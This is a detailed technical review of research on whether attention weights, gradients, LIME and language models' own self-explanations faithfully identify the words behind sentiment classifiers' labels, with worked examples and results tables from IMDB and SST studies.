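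The version published at a conference that June also includes limitations missing from an earlier draft. The finding is restricted to recurrent encoders, and the weights found by the search may be unlikely given the parameters of the attention layer. The second limitation matters because the search replaced the real weights without testing whether the classifier could have computed the new ones.

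### Can a trained model produce the misleading weights?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation tests convincing. Their first objection is that experimenters can't treat attention weights as separate, exchangeable parts, because the attention layer computes them from the states and training adjusts both together. A program that picks new weights separately for each review has a lot of freedom, since an average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 weights and the output is a single number. To show that the weights are arbitrary, one would need a complete model that computes very different weights for all reviews and still gives the same outputs.

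Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train one. Their adversary is an LSTM of the same design as the original, and it learns by minimising, for each review,

|pₐ − p_b| − λ × KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a stands for the adversary and b for the original model. The first term is the difference between their output probabilities. KL is another measure of how far the two sets of weights differ, and a larger λ rewards the adversary more for differing. The table shows some of the results on the IMDB test reviews, where the original model has an F1 of 0.902.

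| λ | F1 | Average change in output | Divergence of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0004 | 0.906 | 0.015 | 0.202 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight the adversary with a divergence of 0.405. Its weights differ from the original model's about as much as if two tokens had swapped weights of 0.9 and 0.1, yet it labels reviews as accurately as the original. They acknowledge that such results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they consider the effect in the original paper greatly exaggerated, because the review-by-review search reached larger divergences with smaller changes in output. In one of their IMDB examples, which contains the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the weight on a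 single arbitrary token, while the trained adversary gave several tokens more than 0.1 each.

The next row of the table weakens their case more. With λ at 0.001, the divergence is 89% of the maximum and F1 is still 0.905. The output differs from the original model's by 0.022 on average, but it differs by 0.011 even when the adversary is trained only to copy the original, so the very different weights add only about 0.011. Jain and Wallace had not shown that such a model exists, as Wiegreffe and Pinter rightly said, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiment produced one for IMDB.

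The first row of the table supports Wiegreffe and Pinter. A model trained only to copy the original's outputs, with no reward for different weights, had a divergence of 0.043. Ordinary training seems to lead to much the same weights, even though very different ones would work about as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on the short sentences of SST, but on hospital notes of patients without diabetes they varied so much that the large divergences found by the search look less remarkable. The stability of the weights therefore depends on the data, and a user can check it by training a classifier several times and comparing the highlights.

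### One explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is that finding another set of attention weights that produces the same output doesn't make the first set wrong, because attention gives "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

A repetitive review can have more than one reasonable explanation. If an LSTM's attention weights could move from "waste" to "boring" without changing the output, highlighting either word might be acceptable, since either could be enough for the label.

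But the claim that several explanations can be valid justifies an attention highlight only if each recurrent state mainly represents its own word, and the recurrent layers don't guarantee that. In the printed example, the weights moved to "was", which isn't a second reason for calling a review negative. The state at "was" may be sufficient for the label, but the reader sees only the word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accept this. They write that whether their objection succeeds depends on what people want from an explanation. If it only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative attention weights is no problem, but testing plausibility requires human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not consult. If it has to show which inputs were responsible for the output, they agree that alternatives matter. When a model can produce the same prediction from many different sets of weights, analyzing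 its attention does not reveal how it uses the input. A developer who suspects a shortcut needs the second kind of explanation, so this objection offers little reassurance.

### Do the learned weights contain useful information?

Weights that are easy to replace might still identify the words the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifier needs learned weights by training an LSTM that gives every state the same weight. On IMDB, its F1 was 0.879, compared with 0.902 for learned weights. On two sets of news articles, the difference was less than 0.01. They left the news datasets out of the later tests because weights that a model doesn't need can't explain much about it.

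The gain from attention on IMDB is larger, but still only 2.3 points. An LSTM can evidently label most reviews correctly from a plain average of its states, which helps explain why shuffling the weights often changes little. Words can therefore be strongly highlighted even when the label hardly depended on where the weights were.

In a further test, they used the weights to guide a much simpler model, which processes each token separately and knows nothing about its neighbours. They fixed the weights for each review in advance and trained the simple model to label reviews from the weighted average. The scores on IMDB were:

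| Source of the weights | F1 of the simple model |
|---|---|
| The same weight for every token | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.700 |

The simple model performs better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learns itself, so the LSTM's weights can't be arbitrary. They must be larger for words that indicate the sentiment even out of context. The simple model performs much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversary's weights are not a genuine alternative to the LSTM's.

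This test measures how useful the highlighted words are for labelling reviews, which is slightly different from whether the LSTM relied on them. The LSTM computes its weights after processing the whole review, so they may carry information about its prediction. If it gives more weight to praise in reviews it classifies as positive and to complaints in those it classifies as negative, then the weights the simple model receives for a mixed review already emphasise the words that match the LSTM's label. That could help explain how a model without context matches the LSTM's score of 0.902.

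The adversary's result can also be read as support for Jain and Wallace. The adversary in this test, which has a divergence of 0.615, reaches an F1 of 0.905 with its weights over LSTM states, but the same weights give only 0.700 over separate words. The adversary gets its accuracy from words that its weights do not highlight, because the states at the highlighted positions contain information about the rest of the review. Explaining its labels by its attention weights would therefore be misleading, although it is a complete trained model and as accurate as the original. Its training rewarded unusual weights, so it doesn't show that the weights of ordinary LSTMs are misleading in the same way, only that a model can have misleading weights despite high accuracy.

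### Erasing states

At about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested in *Is Attention Interpretable?* whether attention weights show which states matter to the layers that follow. This is a more modest question than whether the weights explain the role of words. To remove a state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and ran the last layer again. This avoids the garbled text of ordinary deletion tests because the review stays complete.

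One of their four datasets is also called IMDB, but it is a different collection, with about 136,000 reviews in ten rating classes and an average of 395 words per review. Their models classify only 45% to 50% of these reviews correctly. The other three datasets are Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews and Yahoo Answers questions.

For a two-class model, the earlier formula shows what such a test should find. If L is the logit, removing state t and rescaling changes it by

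αₜ (L − zₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

Removing a state therefore changes the logit only if the state has some weight and its zₜ differs from the average. Suppose L is −0.2, so the label is negative. One state has a weight of 0.5 and a zₜ of −0.2, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a zₜ of −3. An attention highlight would colour the first state's word five times as strongly as the second's. But removing the first state changes nothing, while removing the second raises the logit from −0.2 to 0.11 and makes the label positive.

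In the experiments, removing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were nearly equal. The highest weight therefore contains information about importance. But removing that state left the label unchanged in the vast majority of texts, including in models that average over a few sentences instead of hundreds of words.

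Serrano and Smith then ranked the states and removed them in order until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking and with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. That gradient measures how the output would change if a state's weight increased, so it includes the information about zₜ that the attention weight lacks.

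Ranking states by attention often beat a random order but did much worse than ranking them by gradient. In every model whose states mix in neighbouring words, the gradient order needed fewer removals to change the label at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often worked slightly better still. The gradient order may not be the best either, but attention can't rank states accurately if another order so often changes the label with fewer removals.

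The number of words each state covered also made a large difference. Serrano and Smith compared recurrent models with convolutional models, whose states cover a word and the two words on either side, and with models without mixing, whose states cover one word each. When the attention layer averaged over all the words, recurrent models often kept their label until a large share of the states had been removed. Convolutional models changed their label much sooner, and models without mixing changed it sooner still. In the models without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent layers spread the evidence from a few informative words over many states. This also fits the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found in models without recurrence.

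Late label changes are weaker evidence against attention than the comparison with the gradient. They occurred with every ranking, and a text that repeats its message would produce them even if each state represented only its own word. The test also counts only changes of the top label, but in a ten-class task a state could considerably change the relative probabilities of eight and nine stars without changing which is higher.

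### States that point the same way

Mohankumar and colleagues used conicity to measure how similar the hidden states are. Conicity is the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text, and it is 1 if all states point in the same direction. It was 0.69 in an ordinary LSTM trained on IMDB, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. Any weighted average of vectors in a narrow cone also lies in that cone, so very different attention weights can give nearly the same average and hence nearly the same output.

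A cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the states are less alike than this summary might suggest. Whether the weights matter depends on how much zₜ varies, which conicity measures only indirectly. Two states a few degrees apart can have different values of zₜ if the classifier is sensitive to the direction in which they differ, and moving weight between two states at right angles changes nothing if their zₜ is the same.

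Changing the states gives better evidence for the explanation. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a "Diversity LSTM" with a penalty for high conicity, and an "Orthogonal LSTM", which subtracts from each new state the part that points along the mean of the earlier ones. Shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of these models significantly, whereas it had made little difference in the ordinary LSTM on several datasets. In most tasks, removing the states with the highest weights also changed the label after fewer removals than in the ordinary LSTM.

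On IMDB, the Diversity LSTM's conicity fell to 0.08. To see whether its attention had moved to more useful words, the team trained a separate program to select a rationale, a small set of words from which each model could still predict the label. Rationales made up 21.7% of a review for the ordinary LSTM and received 47.2% of its attention. For the Diversity LSTM, they made up 16.9% and received 76.1%. A rationale word therefore received about 4.5 times the average attention, up from 2.2 times in the ordinary LSTM. Pearson's correlation between attention and gradients also rose, from 0.80 to 0.89, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them stayed at 0.09, so their agreement did not improve by that measure.

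The penalty cost little accuracy, but it may have removed much of what the LSTM gained from context:

| Classifier on IMDB | Accuracy | Conicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 89.49% | 0.69 |
| Orthogonal LSTM | 88.71% | 0.18 |
| Diversity LSTM | 88.54% | 0.08 |
| Attention over separate words | 88.29% | not reported |

On film reviews, the ordinary LSTM is only 1.2 points more accurate than a model that processes each word separately, and the Diversity LSTM is only 0.25 points more accurate. The Diversity LSTM's attention may be easier to interpret on these reviews partly because the model uses context less, but the differences are too small to establish whether this is so. For question answering, however, the new models remain far more accurate than the one without context.

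Mohankumar and colleagues also found that ordinary LSTMs give disproportionate attention to punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM, compared with 3.1% in the Diversity LSTM. They suggest that the ordinary LSTM's states summarise the surrounding text, so the state at a full stop can hold the sentiment of the whole sentence. If so, a highlight on the full stop correctly shows which state the model used, but not which words supplied the information in it. Annotators who compared the two models' highlights on Yelp preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 72.3% of cases, though their preference concerns how plausible the highlights are.

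### What both sides accept

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that some trained LSTMs can make the same predictions with very different attention weights. They write that this should caution anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model connects its input to its output. They do not claim that a high weight on a word shows that the word caused the label.

Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several valid explanations. They would prefer a model to highlight all of them, but acknowledge that one sufficient explanation may satisfy other people. They leave open whether other kinds of attention would do better, and mention designs that select a few words and base the label only on those.

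Lopardo and colleagues point out that both positions rest mainly on experiments. The results therefore apply to the models and datasets tested. For IMDB, the models were LSTMs with a single attention layer and an F1 of about 0.9.

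## Do attention weights explain the labels of transformers?

In the LSTMs of the 2019 dispute, each word had one attention weight. The basic version of BERT has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. A head is one attention operation with its own parameters, and it computes a weight for every ordered pair of tokens. For a review of 292 tokens, one head produces about 85,000 weights and the whole model about 12 million. Colouring the review by attention requires reducing these to 292 scores, one per token.

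Most methods start with the one token whose final vector the model uses to predict the label. In BERT, this is the marker before the review, here called the summary token. In a prompted language model such as Llama, where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, it is the last token of the prompt. Keeping only this token's attention weights in the last layer still leaves one weight per head for each word.

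Averaging the heads and taking their maximum can produce different highlights. Suppose a layer has two heads, and no word other than these two gets more than 0.05 from either:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| "film" | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Averaging the attention weights across heads ranks "film" first, while taking the maximum ranks "dull" first. The model uses neither number. Each head uses its weights to average its own set of vectors, so a weight of 0.4 may matter much more in one head than in another.

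Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network to combine the attention heads. The network takes the weights between the summary token and a word, in both directions, and predicts whether people would mark the word as a reason for the label. On SST-2, its F1 against human rationales was 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the best of thirteen other methods. The highlights are more plausible as a result, but they need not show what BERT used, because the network was trained to predict what people mark.

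Attention is also only part of what a transformer computes. Each layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A heatmap of attention weights leaves out both steps.

### A one-layer classifier

Lopardo and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a transformer simple enough to analyse. It has one layer with several heads, followed by a linear output layer. A head multiplies each token's embedding by a matrix to get a value vector, and it averages the value vectors using the summary token's attention weights. Let αₜ be the weight of token t, and let zₜ be the number that the output layer computes from its value vector. With one head, the logit for "positive" is

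f = Σₜ αₜ zₜ

With several heads, the logit is the average of their results. The LSTM's logit had the same form, but there the state at "was" could contain the sentiment of "waste". Here the value vector depends only on the word itself and its position, so zₜ really does belong to the word. The main objection to attention in LSTMs therefore doesn't apply, and the weights can still mislead, as an invented example shows:

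| Token | Attention weight αₜ | zₜ | Contribution αₜzₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "dull" | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| "wonderful" | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

The logit is 0.2, so the label is positive. A highlight based on attention would make "film" darkest, though it contributes nothing to the logit. "Dull", which counts against the label, would be second, and "wonderful", the only word that supports the label, would be palest. The attention weights can't show how each word affects the logit because they leave out the value vectors and the output layer.

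Gradients include both. For one head, the first theorem of Lopardo and colleagues amounts to

gradient for token t = αₜ × [u + (zₜ − f) r]

where u is the gradient of zₜ and r is the gradient of the token's raw attention score, both with respect to its embedding. The first term is the effect of changing what the token contributes. The second is the effect of drawing more attention to it, which raises the logit only if zₜ is higher than f. Both terms are multiplied by αₜ, so a token with almost no attention has almost no gradient. This helps explain why attention and gradients often correlate. But u can point in a direction that lowers the logit, and then a large attention weight goes with a negative score.

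The second theorem concerns LIME, in a version that replaces removed words with the unknown-word token. The score of a word that occurs once is approximately

1.5 × (αₜzₜ − α′ₜz′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and z′ₜ are the values for the unknown-word token at the same position, and the result is again averaged over heads. If z′ₜ is 0, the formula gives "film" a score of 0, "dull" −0.9 and "wonderful" 1.2, which are the true contributions multiplied by 1.5. A replacement token that contributes about as much as the word would bring the score close to zero, so LIME depends on what fills the gap even in this simple model.

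The gradient formula is exact for this classifier, but the LIME formula is an approximation for long texts. It assumes many samples, a wide bandwidth and no repeated words. It also assumes that the review is much shorter than the model's maximum input length, with padding tokens filling the rest.

Lopardo and colleagues trained their classifier on IMDB, using 20,000 reviews for training and 5,000 for validation. The classifier accepts at most 256 tokens. Many IMDB reviews are longer, so they fill every position and violate the last assumption. The formula matched LIME closely on the review printed in the paper, which has 99 tokens, 71 of them distinct. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the formula and LIME's scores was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores were.

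The bigger limitation is that BERT has more layers, connections that bypass attention, and nonlinear steps. To see whether attention and LIME are still related in a deeper model, Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers, each with six attention heads. Its accuracy was 82.22%, lower than the 2011 word-count classifier's. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME's scores and the average attention in the first layer was −0.424, but it rose to 0.672 when they ignored the sign of LIME's scores. Many of the words with high attention seem to be ones that LIME also scored as important, but the attention weights didn't show which label each word favored. A single review can't establish how common this is.

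### Weighting by vector length

The simplest fix is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* proposed (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020). This accounts for the fact that a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the sum.

They tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages, using BERT before any training on labels. Full stops, commas and the token that separates two texts received large weights, but their vectors were short, so they contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. One interpretation is that when a head has no useful information to collect, it puts its weight on a token that adds almost nothing. If so, a highlighted full stop would indicate that the head collected little, whereas Mohankumar and colleagues suggested that an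 LSTM's state at the full stop may summarise the sentence.

Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between vector length and a word's frequency rank was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 for attention weights.

The correction still leaves out the output layer. In the one-layer example, "film" could have a long value vector at right angles to the direction that the output layer measures, which would give it a large weighted length even though its zₜ would be 0. Lengths are also never negative, so "dull" would look like support for the positive label.

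### Following attention through the layers

A second problem is that by the last layer, the vector at "film" may contain information from "dull". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offered two ways to trace attention back to the original words. Both average the heads in each layer and then mix the resulting table of weights, W, with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

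The second half represents the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector around attention. The first method, attention rollout, multiplies these tables from the last layer down to the first. For each word, this multiplies the weights along every path from the summary token to that word and adds up the products.

Consider a model with two layers and three tokens. In the second layer, the summary token gives "film" a weight of 0.8 and "dull" 0.2. In the first layer, "film" and "dull" both attended only to "dull", and the summary token gave itself 0.2 and each word 0.4. After mixing with the identity matrix, the summary token's second-layer weights are 0.5 for itself, 0.1 for "dull" and 0.4 for "film". The corresponding first-layer weights on "dull" are 0.2, 1 and 0.5, so the rollout score of "dull" is

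0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the summary token to each word. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the paths to "dull" give it a score of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7.

| Token | Last-layer weight | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
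| "dull" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "film" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both methods move "dull" ahead of "film". Flow scores don't add up to 1 because the method calculates each word's score separately. Flow is also slow. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a review multiplies the running time by sixteen.

The two repairs, rollout and flow, worked fairly well on a grammar task in which a six-layer transformer predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The rank correlation with gradients was 0.46 for last-layer attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. The correlation with the effect of replacing one token at a time was 0.29 for attention and about 0.7 for both repairs. For DistilBERT's sentiment labels on SST-2, the correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order. The repairs hardly helped there, though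 gradients are themselves an uncertain measure of importance.

Rollout and flow describe how attention mixes tokens, but they leave out the value vectors and the classifier, so swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" in the output layer would not change their scores. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) reports that rollout on SST-2 often gave high scores to the summary token, punctuation and function words. Kancharla judged the highlights by eye, but one would expect this result from a method that does not account for the short vectors Kobayashi and colleagues found.

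Abnar and Zuidema warn of a further bias in models like Llama, whose tokens can attend only backwards. Every later token can attend to the early ones, so both methods favour the beginning of the text unless the user corrects for this. In a prompted classifier, the text usually begins with the instruction, not the review.

### Combining attention with gradients

Gradients can supply the missing information about the label, as they did when Serrano and Smith ranked hidden states. In the one-layer example, the gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight is zₜ if the other weights are held fixed. Multiplying it by the weight gives αₜzₜ, the token's exact contribution. In a deeper model, the product is only an approximation, but it covers all the later steps, including the classifier. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also uses gradients, combining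 them with layer-wise relevance propagation so that the scores depend on the label being explained. The paper criticises the original tests of rollout and flow for comparing them only with raw attention and not with other attribution methods.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) measures what the gradient adds for BERT on IMDB. It averages over all layers and heads and sets negative gradients to zero, so only words that support the label get credit. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

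| Scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.039 | 0.302 |
| Attention from the summary token | 0.133 | 0.237 |
| The same, multiplied by positive gradients | 0.236 | 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM (the same product, summed over all pairs of tokens) | 0.115 | 0.229 |
| SHAP | 0.178 | 0.179 |

Multiplying the attention weights by the gradient raises comprehensiveness from 0.133 to 0.236, which is higher than SHAP's score, and needs only one forward and one backward pass. SHAP is still better on sufficiency. It also matters which tokens' attention is used. Grad-SAM, which includes the weights between ordinary words, scores worse on comprehensiveness than plain attention from the summary token. All of these figures come from reviews with many masked words, so they share the weaknesses of other deletion tests.

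### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone would try to improve attention weights as explanations when other methods for scoring words already exist. Their argument depends on who wants the explanation and why. In most of the papers they discuss, the implied user is a developer who wants to know which words mattered most to a prediction. Gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out are designed to measure this, and they cover the whole computation from the words to the output. An attention weight describes one step in the middle, when each word's vector may already contain information from other words.

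They also reject the argument that attention is more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, because anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the standard could use them instead of attention.

This is a strong case against choosing attention on the grounds that it is easy to extract. It shows that the alternatives address the right question, but not that their answers are accurate. Bastings and Filippova recommend no particular method and acknowledge that some give unreliable results. They also accept that attention may be useful for other goals, such as finding out what individual heads do.

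*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the papers that followed the 2019 exchange and concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task. Attention seems most informative about grammar. For example, some heads in BERT regularly link verbs to their objects. But that is a pattern across many texts, while a highlighted review is supposed to explain one label. Bibal and colleagues also note that few studies had examined attention as an explanation in models with several heads.

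One line of work in the survey separates effective attention, the part of the attention weights that affects a head's output, from the part that doesn't. A head in basic BERT averages vectors of 64 numbers. For a review of 292 tokens, 292 weights therefore determine only 64 numbers, so many different sets of weights give exactly the same average. The survey also reports that attention flows are Shapley values, while raw attention weights are not. But these Shapley values divide up the flow through the network of weights, not the classifier's logit, so the result doesn't make flow a faithful explanation of the label.

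### Attention in a 70-billion-parameter model

Huang and Chan found that attention did better than gradients on IMDB with Llama-3.1-70B, in a test that used a softer form of deletion. This suggests that covering the whole computation, as gradients do, is not enough to make them better than attention.

Their test treats each importance score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping a token. It replaces the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros and compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. The measure of change is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 when they don't overlap. Let D₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. One run keeps the high-scoring tokens, and another removes them by using 1 minus each score as the probability of keeping a token:

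keeping score = (D₀ − D_keep) / D₀, or 0 if this is negative

removal score = D_remove / D₀

Higher values are better for both. An earlier version of the test was seriously flawed because a method with generally high scores kept more of the review. On IMDB with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores did better on the keeping test (0.132 against 0.089), largely because the model saw more text.

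Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target share. For example, two tokens with scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.40. For a target of 0.60, the power is 0.5, and the scores become 0.8 and 0.4. The tokens' ranking stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

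Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies each token's value vector by the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the output of attention, multiplies the result by a token weight, and sets negative scores to zero. By the chain rule, the first product is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, so the method is close to the combination that Eggen and colleagues tested. However, Grad-ELLM replaces the usual attention weights with more even ones, to give some credit to tokens that resemble the most attended one. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) argues for the same chain-rule equivalence in the image-and-text method that Huang and Chan adapted.

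The results for IMDB with Llama-3.1-70B were:

| Method | Keeping score | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.745 | 0.185 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.735 | 0.211 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.721 | 0.188 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.715 | 0.207 |
| Random | 0.707 | 0.182 |
| Gradient | 0.704 | 0.165 |
| Gradient × input | 0.698 | 0.170 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.694 | 0.161 |

Attention beat random scores on both measures, while the gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT did worse than random on both. The differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. The gradient's shortfall of 0.003 on the keeping score is probably meaningless, but attention beat random scores by almost 0.03 on each measure. Grad-ELLM had an advantage over the other methods because Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it combines for each dataset and model.

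Attention also beat random scores on both measures with the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Gradients failed less consistently. With one of these models, the gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT all beat random on both measures and beat attention on removal. Attention had a clearer lead under ordinary deletion. When Huang and Chan removed tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, the attention order changed the label of IMDB reviews more often than any gradient method did, for both smaller models. These results may not hold for other models, since Basu and Chakraborty's win rates for attention on IMDB ranged from worse than random to nearly perfect.

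### Good scores from incomplete information

These results don't refute the objection that attention weights leave out the value vector and the output layer. In the one-layer model, a token's contribution is αₜzₜ, so a token with almost no attention contributes almost nothing unless its zₜ is very large. Attention weights alone can therefore rule out many neutral words. Since most words in a review are neutral, this may be enough to beat a random ranking, even if the remaining words are ranked poorly.

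The soft test also can't penalise attention for not showing whether a word supports or opposes the label, because it measures how much the model's probabilities change, regardless of direction. Removing "dull" from a positive review changes these probabilities, so a method gets credit for ranking "dull" highly even when a reader would take the highlight as support for the positive label.

The test can even rate a word as important when it contributes nothing, because removing it changes the weights of the others. In the one-layer example, "film" has an attention weight of 0.5 and a contribution of 0. If the model stops attending to "film", the weights of "dull" and "wonderful" double to 0.6 and 0.4, and the logit rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the test would rate "film" as important.

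To exclude the effect of shifting weights, Huang and Chan repeated the test on the smaller models with the attention weights fixed at their values for the full review. Several methods then beat attention on average over five datasets, and Huang and Chan conclude that some attended words have little effect on the output. On IMDB, the gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT beat attention on both measures with one model, but attention still had the highest score on both with the other. The shifting of weights therefore can't be the only reason attention does well with that second model.

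## Can a language model name the words behind its own label?

A prompted language model can explain its label in words, and often does so unasked. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT only whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film is positive. The reply adds that "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth" suggest admiration. Such a list needs no gradients or repeated runs, so it takes the least computation of any explanation available for a commercial model.

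A language model's list of the words behind its label also differs in kind from an importance score. Leave-one-out, for example, gives 0 to a word whose removal doesn't change the output, but a model can list a word that had no effect on its label. The model writes the list as it writes any text, one likely token after another. It may include "awful" because that word determined the label, or because people who explain negative reviews usually cite words like it.

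The same parameters produce the label and the list of words, so the model could in principle draw on whatever produced the label when it writes the list. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### The redaction check

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a check that needs only the model's written answers:

1. The model labels a review. The prompt warns that some words may appear as [REDACTED] and allows four answers: "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown".
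2. In a new session, the model lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. A program replaces the listed words with [REDACTED] and repeats the first prompt in another new session. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the review.

The new sessions keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. The team ran the check on the IMDB test reviews and kept only those the model had labelled correctly.

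Mistral 7B's lists passed far more often than any other model's. Llama 2 70B's lists did poorly on IMDB but well on two other tasks, answering simple questions about short stories and judging whether one text implies another. The smallest Llama 2 and Falcon models did very poorly. Falcon 40B did best when the models had to redact the review themselves. Llama 2 and Mistral did well at rewriting the review with the opposite sentiment but Falcon did not, and no model was reliable at all three of listing, redacting and rewriting.

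One IMDB review calls a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time". Llama 2 70B listed "awful" and "worst" as the important words, but it still labelled the review negative when both were redacted. The list and the result were the same for all six wordings of the prompt, including one that asked how "you" would classify the review and one that asked how "a human" would. When the model had to redact the important words itself, it hid "America", "Irish" and part of the hero's name, but left "awful" and "worst" in place.

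### What a pass or a failure means

The failure shows that the model did not need "awful" and "worst" to call the review negative, but these words may still have influenced the label. The rest of the review criticizes the setting and the accent, so the model had other evidence for the label, as in the toy model. Madsen and colleagues add that a different prompt might have produced a better list, but they still consider a single failing prompt a serious problem because ordinary users won't try six prompts.

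A pass can also mislead, because the prompt doesn't limit the length of the list and a model could pass by listing every word. The result also depends on how readily a model answers "unknown". A model that gave that answer whenever it saw a few [REDACTED] marks would pass with almost any list, and even a perfect list would fail if the model always guessed. This could account for some of Mistral's lead, and redacting the same number of random words would show how much.

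Madsen and colleagues also point out that a model could pass without any information about its own workings. If it imitates people well enough both when it labels and when it explains, its explanations will match its labels. Its lists would then be right whenever it relies on the same words as human readers, but wrong in the cases that matter most to a developer. A model that relied on an actor's name or a typed "7/10" would still list "wonderful", because a person would cite that word.

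### Listed words and computed scores on the same reviews

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared the phrases that models named as influential with importance scores. It used snippets of one to three sentences from 200 IMDB reviews in Pang and Lee's older collection, in which people had marked the important phrases. Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma labelled each snippet and then named the phrases that had influenced them most. For all three models, the phrases they named were uncorrelated with gradient × input and with attention weights multiplied by gradients. The named phrases matched the human marks exactly in some snippets and not at all in others.

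The lack of correlation is weak evidence that the model named the wrong phrases, because the computed scores may be inaccurate. Gradient × input barely beat random scores in an earlier deletion test on IMDB. The two are also hard to compare because every token in a phrase counts equally, while the computed scores vary from token to token.

In the deletion test on the same snippets, the phrases that people had marked did better than those the two larger models named, though the people had never seen the models. Randl and colleagues conclude that the models' lists do well in deletion tests because the models imitate human judgement, a possibility that the redaction check does not rule out. *Mind the Gap* (Randl et al., 2025), a later study of models with up to 70 billion parameters, calls the named phrases the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

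Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's own scores with two removal methods on 100 film-review sentences from SST. ChatGPT gave every word a score from −1 to 1 and stated its confidence in the label. It returned no probabilities, so the team computed leave-one-out and LIME from changes in the stated confidence. These are the results when the label came before the scores:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
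|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 |

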